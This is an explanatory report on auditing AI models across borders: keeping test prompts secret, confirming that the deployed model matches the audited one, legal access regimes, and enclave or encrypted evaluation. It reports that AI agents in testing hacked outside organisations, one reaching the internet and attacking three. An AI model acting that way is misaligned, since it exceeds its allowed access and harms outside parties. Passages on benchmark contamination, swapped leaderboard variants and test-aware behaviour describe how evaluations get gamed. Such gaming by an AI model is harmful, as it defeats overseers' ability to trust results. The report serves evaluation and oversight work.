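# Auditing AI models across borders without sharing weights or test data, and confirming that the audited model is the one deployed

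## What a cross-border AI audit has to prove

In an AI audit, an outside party examines an AI system or the company behind it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines audits of the most capable systems as those in which independent experts, with access to non-public information, verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against standards. Much of that work concerns people and procedures, but one part is a simple test in which the evaluator asks a model questions and scores the answers. This test becomes harder to carry out when the evaluator, the model's owner and the people who will use the model are in different countries and have limited reason to trust each other.

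In a hypothetical case, a developer in country A has trained a model, M. An evaluation institute in country B has written 600 prompts to test whether M will help with dangerous requests, and has shown them to nobody. In country C, a provider (the developer or a licensed company) sells a service under M's name, and C's regulator wants to know whether the institute's result holds for that service.

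The institute could easily run the test through the developer's API (application programming interface), the channel through which one program sends requests to another, but all 600 prompts would then arrive on the developer's machines as readable text. The institute could instead ask for M's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, and run M on its own machines. But anyone who holds the weights can run and copy the model, so developers guard them closely. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which a developer gave an outside evaluator readable frontier weights just to keep a benchmark secret. Contracts commonly forbid the developer to log the prompts, but the institute still has to trust the developer to comply, and Trask and colleagues point out that prompts can accidentally end up in later training data.

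*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that Google worked with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and others to test a Gemini model in an environment that hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

### Three separate claims

Suppose the institute reports that M refused 580 of the 600 prompts. Before the regulator in C can rely on that number, someone has to supply evidence for each of these:

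1. The agreed test ran, complete and unaltered, and its prompts stayed secret.
2. It ran on M.
3. The service on sale in C is M.

Proving any two of these claims does not prove the third. If the institute tested M and C's users get M, but the developer saw the prompts beforehand, the score of 580 may measure only how well the developer prepared for those 600 prompts. If the prompts stayed secret and C's users get M, but the developer loaded a more cautious variant on the day of the test, the score describes a model that is not on the market. If the prompts stayed secret and the institute tested M, but the provider in C serves a cheaper model under the same name, the score does not help the regulator.

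Other papers divide the problem in similar ways. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, split any safety claim into two assertions: that some configuration passed an evaluation, and that people who later use the system under the same name reach that configuration. They call a claim "unbound" when the link to the later system is missing, because the claim may be true of some system but nobody can work out which. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running audits inside protected hardware, divides the goals more finely, with separate entries for the model's identity, the audit's version, the secrecy of weights and test data, and the link between the audited model and the answers users receive.

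### Why the prompts have to stay secret

A language model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text about the length of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called sampling temperature controls how the software picks. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable ones more often, so the same prompt can get different answers. Some services also report log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens. The natural logarithm of one half is about −0.69, and that of a probability near 1 is close to 0.

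Training adjusts a model's weights to make the training text more probable. If that text contains a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), the model may later reproduce memorised answers, and its score then no longer measures ability. Researchers call this benchmark contamination.

*Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provided the first broad evidence of leakage, though it is now dated. The researchers tested 31 open models on two collections of maths problems. They measured how well each model predicted the wording of the original problems and of paraphrases, using log probabilities and checking whether the model could complete runs of five tokens exactly. A model that does much better on the original than on the paraphrase has probably seen the original before. About half of the models seemed to have trained on the benchmarks' practice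 problems, which is legitimate but makes comparisons unfair if nobody discloses it. Some models showed signs of having seen the test problems too. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, correctly completed every run the researchers tried in 25 problems from one test set. Xu and colleagues caution that their measure does not prove cheating.

Newer models had the same problem. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test that used one model to prompt three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for material they had memorized from a public programming benchmark. All three could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and called for more tests that experts write privately.

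In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much contamination inflates scores by training models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a maths test. The share of problems solved hardly changed with up to about ten copies, but rose sharply at around 100. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. The gains vanished at every model size when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, so the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve the problems. Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models and cut those of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40.

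These numbers are hard to apply to a commercial model. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. The effect grew with model size, which suggests that a big model might need fewer copies. But extra training on fresh text diluted the contamination, and commercial models are trained on a great deal of fresh text. Contamination late in training may be a more realistic worry. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on a model with seven billion weights that had already finished its main training. After three passes over six benchmarks, mixed with 10,000 clean examples, the model averaged 53.3%, against 42.5% for a version given 15,000 clean examples and no benchmarks.

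A leak is worse for the institute's 600 prompts than for a maths test. Testing through the API reveals the questions but not the answers. Xu and colleagues call this an "input leak", as distinct from a leak of both. The missing answers give a maths benchmark some protection, but the desired answer to a dangerous request is nearly always a refusal, which the developer can supply without help.

### When the tested model is not the released one

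Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena (now Arena), turns the votes into scores. In April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced that an "experimental chat version" of its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, had scored 1417. Meta released a different version for download. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard. When LMArena tested the released version, it ranked 32nd.

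LMArena described the experimental version as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It said Meta should have made this clearer, and it changed its own rules. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (summarised in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

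In this episode, the model that earned the score was different from the one people could get. The votes were real, and the mismatch did not require a leaked test.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies entered many private variants of a model and published only the best score. Meta entered 27 before releasing Llama 4. Every score is partly luck, so the best of several scores will on average be too high even if all the variants are equally good. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered one model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between.

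Arena disputed much of this. The two scores lay within each other's margins of error, it replied, any company was free to enter variants, and the inflation came to about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. It also objected that a much larger estimate came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores. The objection has some force, since *The Leaderboard Illusion* itself gives the simulated gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.)

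Arena thinks the effect is temporary because a leaderboard keeps collecting fresh votes, and for an audit that reason matters more than the effect's exact size. The institute in B has 600 prompts and will probably run them once, so no later data will correct a lucky variant's score. The institute therefore needs the developer to commit to one version of M before anyone sees a score, and it needs to know whether there were earlier attempts.

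### What counts as the same model

Both claims about M assume that the parties agree on what M is. The weights are its core, but a provider usually also puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's input, and may add filters that block certain requests or answers. Ristea and Mavroudis also count document retrieval, sampling settings, hardware and serving software among the parts that can change while the public name stays the same. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company withdrew it within four days. The model's name never changed, and researchers who had tested it shortly before the update could not tell whether their findings still held. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

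Quantisation, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory, is a harder case. Meta's Llama 4 Scout has 109 billion weights, which take up about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each. At four bits they take up about 55 gigabytes and fit on a single 80-gigabyte processor. The smaller copy usually behaves much like the original, though not identically. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) counts the two as the same model because it defines identity by model family and number of weights alone. Under Ristea and Mavroudis's definition, the quantised copy is a different configuration if the change may materially affect the behaviour under test.

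The looser definition suits a customer who suspects that a provider has swapped a large model for a small one. It isn't enough for the regulator in C, because someone could retrain M to refuse less without changing its family or size. Under this definition, the two versions of Maverick would presumably count as one model too. So the institute, the developer and the regulator have to write down in advance which changes can be made to M before it counts as a different model.

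### Hashes, signatures and p-values

A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and even the slightest change to the file produces an unrelated string. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the string for "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the string for "Hello", which differs by one bit, begins with 185f8db3. The developer can give the institute a hash of M's weights without revealing the weights. If a hash taken later in C matches, the files are the same. A quantised copy will not match, however similarly it behaves. A matching file on a disk in C also does not prove that the service uses that file.

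A digital signature proves who signed a statement and that nobody has altered it since. The signer computes the signature using a secret number, the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The check fails if even one character of the statement has changed. A developer can still sign a false statement, which is one reason people are interested in processors that hold their own keys and sign a hash of the software they have loaded.

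Often the regulator will have no files or signatures, only the service's answers, so it needs a hypothesis test. The test assumes that the service runs M exactly as audited. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose M, at the audited temperature, begins its reply to a certain prompt with "Sure" half the time. The regulator sends the prompt ten times and gets "Sure" nine times. If the service runs M as audited, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as nine to one, in either direction, is 22 in 1,024, so the p-value is about 0.02.

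An honest provider would produce a result like this in about 2% of checks, which does not mean that there is a 98% chance of substitution. If the regulator flags every split of nine to one or more uneven, that 2% is its false-positive rate, and a weekly check would wrongly accuse an honest provider about once a year. Even a real difference may come from a new system prompt or temperature, with the weights unchanged. A split of five to five would not clear the provider either, since a different model may also begin with "Sure" half of the time. More and better-chosen prompts make such a coincidence less likely, but this kind of test cannot prove that there is no difference.

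## Agreeing what may cross a border and whose findings count

Before anyone builds a test environment for M, the developer, the institute and the regulator need answers to four legal questions:

1. Can anyone compel the developer to open M to testing, or does everything depend on its consent?
2. What may leave each country? M's weights are in A, the prompts are in B, and the users and their data are in C.
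3. Who else may see this material once it has changed hands?
4. Can the regulator in C act on a finding from B, and if so, which version of M does the finding cover?

The answers affect the engineering. If A's law forbids the weights to leave, for example, the test has to run in A.

### Who can demand access

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and puts extra duties on the most powerful, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". *Article 92* lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the Act, but only if the office has first asked the company for information and found it insufficient. The office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Lawfare's *How Much Power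 Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to demand information, in Article 91, the foundation of the whole enforcement system.

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but not weights. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it is running. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, which matters because a slow API can make a large test impractical.

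To help keep prompts secret, one provision lets the Commission require the company to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, as far as the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality require. An institute that tests M under a private contract has to negotiate for this. Neither the contract nor the Commission's order can prove that the logging is off.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It may appoint members of the scientific panel directly, choose from a list drawn up after an open call, or use its ordinary procurement procedure. The institute in B could try to qualify, since the regulation sets no nationality requirement, though a particular call may add its own criteria. But the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with M's developer, or any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months. The voluntary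 agreement that lets the institute test M today could therefore count against its appointment, though it would not automatically rule the institute out. The developer may also object to an expert in writing.

Secrets can also leak through the legal process. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The company may then ask for the documents mentioned in those findings, with business secrets blacked out. A limited number of its outside lawyers and technical experts may read unredacted documents on the file but must not pass on what they read. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the company's defence. Anyone who voluntarily hands over a document agrees to this kind of access.

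So if the institute volunteered its 600 prompts as evidence against the developer, experts working for the developer could read them. The institute would do better to submit the score and a hash of the prompt file, and to negotiate before handing over anything more. The developer would object, with some reason, that it cannot rebut the results of a test it has not seen.

All these powers belong to the Commission. If C is an EU member state, its national regulator would have to ask the Commission to use them. If C is outside the EU, the regulator needs a law of its own or the developer's agreement. The Act requires the company that puts the model on the market to give access, which for M is the developer. If a licensed company runs the service in C, the developer may have no control over that company's servers, so the regulator needs a separate way to inspect them.

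### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The first publicly reported inquiry concerns accidents during testing. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

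"Investigating" may overstate how far the matter has gone. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. That is a step short of testing a model under Article 92. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, or €300 million for a company with sales of €10 billion. The implementing regulation also lets it keep a model off the market before opening proceedings, in urgent cases with a risk of serious damage, based on an initial finding that the company broke the law.

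The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, but Bloomberg's sources said they could still count as a failure to assess risks. Constantin reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) that lawyers dispute that the Act reaches this far. The dispute also matters for ordinary audits, because if the exemption covers a model that the developer is still testing internally, the Commission may be unable to compel access to M before release. Any test before then would need the developer's consent.

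### Access by agreement

Except where the EU's powers apply, governments have mostly tested models with the developer's consent. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* says these set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* also reports that it had renegotiated the earlier agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

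Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. This makes sense if the aim is to find out what hostile users could do with a model, but the regulator in C could not use a finding about unfiltered M to learn how often the service there refuses dangerous requests.

Microsoft also signed an agreement with Britain's AI Security Institute. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes different work in each country. The company will work with CAISI to develop shared methods and datasets for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The British work covers high-risk capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how chatbots interact with users in sensitive situations. Microsoft's description mentions no commitment by either government to accept the other's results.

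An agreement from March 2026 is more relevant to the problem of the 600 prompts. CAISI and OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on material that organisations do not share with each other, agreed to study how to run evaluations when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. They plan to use OpenMined's PySyft software. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards. The agreement is for research, so it gives no foreign institute a right to test anything.

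A US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), also told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A draft had proposed 90 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A classified cyber benchmark determines which models qualify. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for releasing a model.

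Officials finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They later declined to produce key documents about it, despite an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the developer told C's regulator that M had been through this process, the regulator would struggle to find out what the process involved.

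Consent from the developer may not be enough if its own government objects. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". By 11 October the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Even an interruption of a few weeks can take up most of the time available for testing a model before release.

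The newest American commitments concern private auditors. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). In December they accepted dates for carrying it out (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 minimum internal standards for those controls are due, and each company should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. None of these dates is a deadline for the auditors to finish. A regulator abroad might find the auditors' reports useful, but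 the companies' promise to hire auditors does not give the regulator a right to read them.

### What may leave each country

The weights are the hardest thing to move. They can stay in A if the test runs on the developer's machines there, but running it in B means sending the weights across a border, and A's export law may apply.

US export law, which covers many of the leading developers, is unsettled. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. More general controls remain, including those on sanctioned parties and weapons-related uses. US chip licences can also depend on who will rent the computing power, even if the chips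 never change owners. A test may therefore need legal clearance because of where the evaluator or data centre is, even if the weights are not moved.

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad does not count as an export if end-to-end encryption protects it to a set standard and nobody intentionally stores it in certain countries. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run M. The exception was written for sending and storing, so it may not cover this step, even inside an enclave, a protected area of a computer whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. The developer should ask the licensing authority before relying on the exception for an enclave in B.

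For personal data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows transfers to countries whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Transfers to other countries need safeguards, such as standard contract terms, or must fit one of a few narrow exceptions. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, treats access by an organisation abroad as a transfer, so these rules apply even if the files stay on a European server.

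The institute can mostly avoid the problem by using invented people in its prompts. A medical-advice test built on real patient records would be much harder to move, and so would logs of real conversations from the service in C. The weights may fall under the same rules. In a December 2024 opinion, the Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract that data from it. If personal data can be extracted from M, sending its weights to B could be a transfer of personal data.

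Test prompts about dangerous requests may also contain technical details that weapons-control laws restrict, and the answers may contain more. M refused 580 of the 600 prompts, and its answers to the other 20 are probably the most sensitive output of the audit. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing to keep all answers inside the test environment and release only the totals.

Classified prompts are even harder to handle because governments normally let only people with clearance see classified material, and only on approved systems. Encryption alone does not satisfy those rules. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, but a foreign regulator might then receive a conclusion without being able to examine the prompts behind it.

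### When one country accepts another's certificate

Governments already accept each other's tests of security products, such as firewalls and smart cards, based on a shared standard called the Common Criteria. The vendor writes a document that identifies the product and lists its claimed protections. A licensed laboratory checks the product against those claims. A national certification body then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

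Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries accept certificates from members' certification bodies, though only some members issue them. By accepting a certificate, a member agrees that a competent laboratory properly evaluated the product against its stated claims. The member does not commit to buying the product, and the certificate carries no government endorsement or warranty. Members may refuse recognition where it would conflict with their own law, and they keep their own rules for products that protect classified information.

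The arrangement also requires members to accept evaluations only up to a certain depth. The Common Criteria has seven standard assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests the product's functions. At EAL4 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and at EAL7 it needs formal, mathematical descriptions of the design. Members recognised certificates up to EAL4 until 2014, when the general limit dropped to EAL2, with an optional check of how the vendor fixes flaws. The limit is still EAL4 for evaluations that follow a detailed specification that members and vendors wrote together for that type of product.

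This is reasonable because deeper evaluations depend more on a laboratory's judgement, which makes it harder for another country to know how far to trust a certificate. The joint specifications reduce that uncertainty by stating what the laboratory has to do. A smaller group of European countries, with closer ties between their certification bodies, went well beyond EAL4 for smart cards.

Every certificate names the version and configuration that the laboratory examined. A certificate for release 4.1 of a firewall does not cover release 4.1 with a protective setting turned off, or release 4.2, in which one changed line of code might introduce a vulnerability. A certificate for M would likewise have to name its whole configuration, not just its weights. A firewall's owner can look up the release number and hash the file, but M's users in C see only a name on a website.

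The analogy is weaker for the test itself. The Common Criteria's requirements are public, and vendors are meant to study them and improve their products to meet them, whereas a developer who studies the 600 prompts makes the test invalid. The regulator in C may therefore have to accept a result from questions that it cannot read either.

The results are also less repeatable. Whether a firewall blocks a certain connection usually has a yes-or-no answer, whereas M's score depends on which prompts the institute wrote, the sampling temperature, and what counts as a refusal. Even if the prompts were a random sample of such dangerous requests, 580 refusals out of 600 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 94.9% to 97.8% for the true refusal rate. Another institute with its own secret prompts could get quite a different score without either having made a mistake.

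Members of the Common Criteria arrangement also check each other's certification bodies, including by observing their work, and AI testing could use similar checks. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A foreign regulator would want to know whether that office can influence what the centre tests or publishes.

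No arrangement of this kind appears to exist for AI models. The International Network for AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings national institutes together on shared methods and joint tests, but it does not oblige regulators to accept anyone's findings. The AI Act leaves some room for such an arrangement. It allows the EU to authorise assessment bodies from countries with which it has a suitable agreement. This provision covers high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, but not Article 92 evaluations. The Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. Companies can already get certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but these concern an organisation's procedures and would not show how M behaves.

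If governments build such an arrangement, the history of the Common Criteria suggests starting small. The regulator in C could agree to accept that a given test ran on a given configuration of M and produced a given score. Accepting another country's conclusion that M is safe would be much riskier, because the two countries may disagree about which risks matter and how many failures are too many.

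### The terms C's regulator would need

The regulator does not have to wait for a treaty. It could sign an agreement with the institute in B and make the developer and the provider accept matching terms, either by contract or, if C's law allows, as a condition of selling the service. The terms would need to cover at least the following:

1. The developer agrees to the test, and both the developer and the provider agree to later checks on the service. A licensed provider signs for itself, because the developer cannot grant access to another company's servers.
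2. The test runs in A unless the developer has cleared any export of the weights with the authorities. The prompts contain no classified material or real personal data, and M's answers stay inside the test environment.
3. The finding identifies M by a hash of its weights and a list of the other parts and settings that the institute tested. It also lists the authorised configurations, meaning the other ways of serving M that the parties agreed in advance would still count as the tested system.
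4. The institute reports the number of prompts and refusals, the temperature, the scoring rule and any earlier attempts. The regulator accepts these as facts and sets its own pass mark. If that mark were 95%, M's raw score of 96.7% would pass, but the lower end of its plausible range would fall just short, so the terms have to specify which number counts.
5. The regulator may send an expert to observe the test and may inspect the institute's records. The institute discloses who funds it and any contracts it has with the developer.
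6. If a court or another agency demands the prompts, whoever receives the demand warns the institute first, where the law permits. The institute stops using any prompts that the developer or its advisers have seen.
7. If a government blocks or interrupts the test, the institute tells the regulator, and the provider may not advertise a partial result as a completed audit.
8. The developer and the provider report changes to the system, and the finding has an expiry date.

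## Choosing how the evaluator reaches the model

These terms settle where the test runs and what the finding must include, but not how to run the institute's prompts on the developer's model. The institute could send its prompts through the API under a no-logging contract, work on the developer's premises, or take a copy of the weights. Both sides could instead send their material to an enclave, or use cryptography to compute on encrypted data. If the question concerns the developer's records more than M's answers, an open AI model inside an enclave could read those records and return only a verdict.

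### What each side wants to hide

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the conflict formally. Let P<sub>M</sub> be the set of information the model's owner wants to keep private, and R<sub>M</sub> the set the owner needs to know. P<sub>E</sub> and R<sub>E</sub> are the corresponding sets for the evaluator. A mutual privacy problem exists when P<sub>M</sub> overlaps with R<sub>E</sub> and P<sub>E</sub> overlaps with R<sub>M</sub>, so that each side needs to know something the other wants to keep private.

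A developer may want to hide the weights, the architecture (the model's internal structure), the training methods and data, the sampling procedure, the details of its safeguards and even which version is running. The evaluator may need much of this information to interpret a result. It may also want a version of the model without safeguards, and log probabilities, which give a precise estimate from fewer repeated questions.

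The evaluator wants to hide its questions, and often its methods and scoring too. Bucknall and colleagues compare the situation to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software in the cars used the steering wheel's position, the speed and other signals to recognise the official test, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer would not need such software, because it controls the system and usually knows when a test is taking place.

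The developer rarely needs to read the evaluators' test questions, but it does need to know that the evaluators are staying within agreed limits and protecting what they learn. If it checks this by watching them work, it sees the questions.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice neglects the evaluator's privacy. Most outside testing goes through the developer's API, and although some developers offer "zero data retention", it is unclear whether an evaluator could verify it. Many proposals for deeper access protect only the developer. One requires the model's owner to read and approve all the audit code. Others, based on cryptographic proofs, assume that the owner can see the whole audit. Evaluators have little power to object, because testing is mostly voluntary and the developer can withdraw. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private"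 set of questions and did not send the fully private set through the API.

Trask and colleagues, who built a technical alternative to contracts, write that contracts and no-logging rules "have long kept external test prompts confidential". *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites the best-known figures on leaks, from a survey which found that 42% of the papers it reviewed may have exposed test data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, about 4.7 million examples in all. These figures do not contradict Trask and colleagues, because the researchers in those papers used the models under terms that did not rule out training on their conversations. The survey shows the danger of testing without a contract that forbids such training. But an evaluator would probably never notice a quiet breach, so the lack of known breaches is weak evidence that contracts work. A contract seems good enough for prompts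 that the evaluator can easily replace.

Another objection is that secrecy makes the test worse. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

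### What the ordinary forms of access expose

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, provide a checklist for comparing the options. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed rules about who can know what, when they can know it and what they can do with it. A secret ballot, for example, reveals the total but not how anyone voted. The idea has five components, which for M would mean:

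- Input privacy: the test uses the prompts and the weights without showing either to the other side.
- Output privacy: nobody can work backwards from the result to the prompts or the weights.
- Input verification: the weights really are M's, and the prompts are the agreed 600.
- Output verification: the agreed test really produced the result.
- Flow governance: nobody can change these rules alone.

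An API with a no-logging contract offers none of these by technical means, since the prompts arrive as readable text and the developer chooses which model answers. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without consent. They also suggest adding canaries to the test, which are distinctive strings that a later model is unlikely to reproduce unless it has trained on them. A canary can therefore reveal a leak only after a model has trained on the test. The advantage of an API is that testing is cheap and flexible, and can include long tasks where M uses tools on the institute's own machines.

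Evaluators on the developer's premises can study the model more closely, by examining its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or fine-tuning it (training it further), and the weights never leave the building. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean teams", whose members may read confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, say that existing approaches are hard to scale because they typically involve long legal agreements, a secure site or tight limits on the questions. A more basic problem is that the evaluators would type the 600 prompts into machines that the developer controls.

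If the developer sends the weights to B, the institute can keep its prompts private and run any test it likes. But the developer cannot take the weights back, a difficulty known in structured transparency as the copy problem. A neutral third party could hold both the weights and the prompts, but both sides would have to trust it, and someone would have to oversee it.

### Replacing the third party with an enclave

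With an enclave, both sides first check a signed statement of the software it has loaded. They then send in their encrypted material, and only the agreed result comes out. Each side normally reviews the other's code beforehand. Either side can black out part of its code if a tool confirms that the hidden part calls only approved functions, which cannot send data out. Both sides must still trust the enclave's software and the chip maker, and trust that the chip maker will not collude with the machine's operator.

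The computing overhead is small. Rajore and colleagues measured 0.054 seconds per example inside an enclave and 0.053 outside, using Llama 2 with seven billion weights. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5% and say the main bottleneck is now legal agreements and code review.

An enclave runs only code that both sides have approved, which limits the tests it can run. That code could easily report log probabilities, and it could read activations if the developer agreed. Long agent tasks are harder. An agent with open internet access could leak secrets, so its tools and any simulated websites would have to run inside the enclave. The largest models also need several linked machines, a setup that Trask and colleagues leave to future work.

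### What pure cryptography costs

Cryptography can remove the need to trust a chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, software splits each secret number into random-looking shares and sends them to different machines. To add 7 and 5, it could split 7 into 52 and −45, and 5 into 20 and −15. One machine adds 52 and 20 to get 72, and the other adds −45 and −15 to get −60. These results combine to 12, but neither machine receives the 7 or the 5. Multiplication is harder because the machines have to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for every token.

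In the experiment by Rajore and colleagues, secure multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per example, about 230 times as long as the unprotected test. The two machines exchanged about 199,000 gigabytes of messages over 5,153 examples, or about 39 gigabytes per example, on a 24-gigabit connection. Over a one-gigabit link between A and B, the transfer alone would take about five minutes per prompt.

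Generating full answers is even slower. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of ways to check AI services, the first such system to handle a model with seven billion weights took about five minutes to generate each token. At that rate, generating the 600 answers at 200 tokens each would take over 400 days.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the constant exchange of messages. The institute encrypts a prompt, the developer's computer adds and multiplies the encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and only the institute can decrypt the result. This arithmetic is also slow, and it can only approximate operations other than addition and multiplication.

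Encrypted computation is quickly getting faster. In September 2026, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen et al.) reported taking 366 seconds to process a 128-token prompt on one Nvidia H100 processor, using a model with eight billion weights. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang et al.) reported 94.5 seconds for the same prompt length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight. These times exclude generating the answer, which *Cachemir* (2026) estimates would take about 1.6 minutes per token. At that rate, one processor would need about 134 days to generate the institute's 120,000 answer tokens. A hundred processors could share the prompts and finish in under two days, but a commercial model may be a hundred times larger, and nobody appears to have run one under encryption.

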